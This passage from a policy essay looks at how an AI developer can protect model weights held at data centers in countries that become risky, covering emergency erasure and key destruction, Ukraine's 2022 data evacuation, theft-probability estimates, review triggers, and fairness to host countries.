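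| Serve users from another site | Hours with spare chips, months without | Nothing at the old site, once the copies are gone |
| Build a replacement | About two years | Nothing at the old site, once the copies are gone |

No longer sending new models to a site is the easiest step to reverse, so a developer can take it on weak evidence. However, it does not protect the model already there.

Destroying a key makes every file encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten backups and stolen disks. This works only if no thief has also copied the key. The developer should give each site its own key, so that destroying one leaves the files at other sites readable.

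Erasing the files is also quick. Overwriting two terabytes at two gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, and many machines can do it at the same time. Finding every copy takes longer, so the developer needs an up-to-date list of copies before the emergency. If the developer doubts the operator, it can't rely on the operator's confirmation that the copies are gone.

Copying the weights to another site takes less than an hour, but moving the work there is slower because the site needs free chips, and installing thousands of them takes months. A developer in a hurry should erase the newest weights first and accept slower service. It can keep using the building for an older or open model, so it doesn't have to decide the future of a $10 billion site on the same day.

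### Ukraine's move in 2022

Ukraine showed in 2022 that a state can move its most important data abroad during an invasion. Until that February, Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law on 17 February, and Russia invaded a week later. Early in the war, a Russian missile hit a government data center.

Amazon brought suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland within days of the invasion, and Ukrainian officials used them to copy records such as land and tax registers. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that the government had moved many of its most important data and services to cloud data centers elsewhere in Europe within ten weeks.

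In one respect, a developer would have an easier job than Ukraine, which had to get its data out of the country before Russia destroyed them. The developer would already have copies of its weights elsewhere, so it would only have to erase the local ones.

Ukraine had one week to spare, and a developer whose contract or host country bans moving or deleting data could spend that week resolving the legal restrictions. Copying data out also leaves the originals behind. Ukraine mainly needed its records to survive, but a developer also needs to keep its weights from being stolen, so moving its service to Warsaw would have achieved little if readable weights stayed in Kyiv.

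### The cost of delay

Suppose that events in a country raise the yearly theft rate at a site to 20 percent. If the weights stay there for d more days, the chance of theft is

P = 1 − exp(−0.20 × d ÷ 365)

| Days until the weights are gone | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 1.6% |
| 70 (Ukraine's ten weeks) | 3.8% |
| 180 | 9.4% |

If the change is equally likely on any day, a developer that reviews its sites once a year would notice it after six months on average. Its average risk from the delay would therefore be about 9.4 percent. Quarterly reviews would cut this to 2.5 percent and monthly reviews to 0.8 percent.

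If a theft would cost $5 billion (an invented figure), each day of waiting adds about $2.7 million in expected losses. A site that earns less than that per day from the newest model should stop serving it immediately, even if the developer has nowhere else to run it.

The formula spreads the danger evenly over time, so it understates the risk for developers that respond slowly. In a coup, most of the danger may come in the first few hours, before anyone abroad has met to discuss it. Reviews are too slow to help in that case, and only automatic erasure is fast enough.

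### Why a better rating doesn't undo past exposure

Suppose that the crisis ends after 180 days and the rate falls back to 0.5 percent a year. The country deserves its good rating again, but there is still a 9.4 percent chance that someone copied the weights in the meantime. By the end of the year, the total chance is

1 − exp(−0.20 × 180/365 − 0.005 × 185/365) ≈ 9.6 percent

Each day adds to the sum inside the brackets, and later days cannot reduce it. An assessor who looked only at the December rating would see a rate of 0.5 percent for the site.

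Finding no sign of a theft should only slightly lower the estimated chance that one happened, since skilled thieves try to leave no trace. The harm from a theft falls as the model ages.

A developer should therefore record where each model's weights have been, for how long, and the estimated rate of theft in each place. If the record shows heavy exposure, the developer can plan for the possibility that a rival has the model, for example by assuming that attackers can study it for weaknesses for as long as they like.

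A new model sent after the crisis isn't exposed in this way unless an intruder left something behind in the machines. The developer should inspect or replace the hardware before sending one.

### What should trigger a review

Insurers, diplomats and cloud companies have to react to risks that change between scheduled reviews, and a developer can borrow methods from each.

Marine insurers use a list of dangerous waters kept by the Joint War Committee, a group of underwriters in London. A shipowner whose ship enters a listed area usually has to tell the insurer and may have to pay more. The committee added Russian and Ukrainian waters in the Black Sea on 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion. Standard war policies let the insurer cancel at seven days' notice, and the policies end automatically if war breaks out between any two of Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China.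 A developer could write similar terms into its contract with an operator, so that certain events end the hosting of new models without a debate.

Governments review their travel advice more often for dangerous countries than for safe ones, and they send embassy staff home when they expect trouble. The United States ordered diplomats' families to leave Kyiv on 23 January 2022 and most of the staff on 12 February. A developer that started removing its weights after the first order would have had a month before Russia invaded. But American intelligence had unusually good warning of that invasion, and no embassy left Seoul before South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024.

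Cloud services are reviewed when their systems change as well as on a schedule. Under FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, providers have had to submit vulnerability scans every month and get significant changes assessed. At a site that stores weights, a new owner, a new maintenance firm, a new neighbouring tenant or a more capable model should count as a significant change.

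Test results can also trigger a new assessment. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. That cutoff was only 11 months old when the NCSC announced it. The result also surprised AISI, which built the test and admitted that it "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A fixed expiry date of about six months would be reasonable for the remote part of an assessment, with an earlier review after any result like this one.

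A secret order cannot trigger a reassessment, so the developer has to rely on protections already in place, such as keeping the encryption keys abroad.

### Overreaction and fairness to host countries

Frequent reviews produce frequent false alarms, which can hurt a host country. It may have built power stations for a data center, and a mistaken downgrade could drive away customers who would otherwise have stayed. Credit ratings offer a precedent. The economists Giovanni Ferri, Li-Gang Liu and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1999 that rating agencies failed to foresee the East Asian financial crisis, then cut countries' ratings further than their economies justified, and that this made the crisis worse.

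Enemies could also exploit a developer that is too quick to withdraw. If a video threatening a data center were enough to make an American company pull its models out of a Gulf state, Iran could disrupt that state's AI services without launching a drone.

The earlier forecasting example produced about 12 false alarms for each real crisis. Suppose the developer withdraws its newest model for a week on each false alarm and for 180 days in the real crisis, and loses $1 million for each day the model is withdrawn. The false alarms cost $84 million and the real crisis $180 million, for a total of $264 million. If the yearly theft rate in the real crisis is 20 percent, withdrawing at once avoids a 9.4 percent chance of theft over the 180 days. The policy is therefore worth its cost only if a theft would cost more than about $2.8 billion. A theft may well cost that much in a frontier model's first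 months, but probably not once open models have nearly matched it.

The objection is valid against re-rating a country whenever an index changes. A two-point change on the Corruption Perceptions Index may come from one analyst, and withdrawing a model over it would be silly as well as unfair. The objection is much weaker against a short pause on new models after soldiers have entered a government building, since the host loses little and the developer can resume in a week.

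A developer can limit the unfairness by using different thresholds for withdrawing models from a country and sending them back. It might withdraw its newest model when the estimated rate rises above 2 percent and send the next one only after the rate has stayed below 1 percent for three months. It would then not have to move models back and forth whenever the rate shifted slightly around 2 percent. It should also tell the host government in advance which events would lead to a pause, and apply the same rules in allied countries and at home. It doesn't need to publish the ratings, because thieves would learn from them where it keeps its best models.
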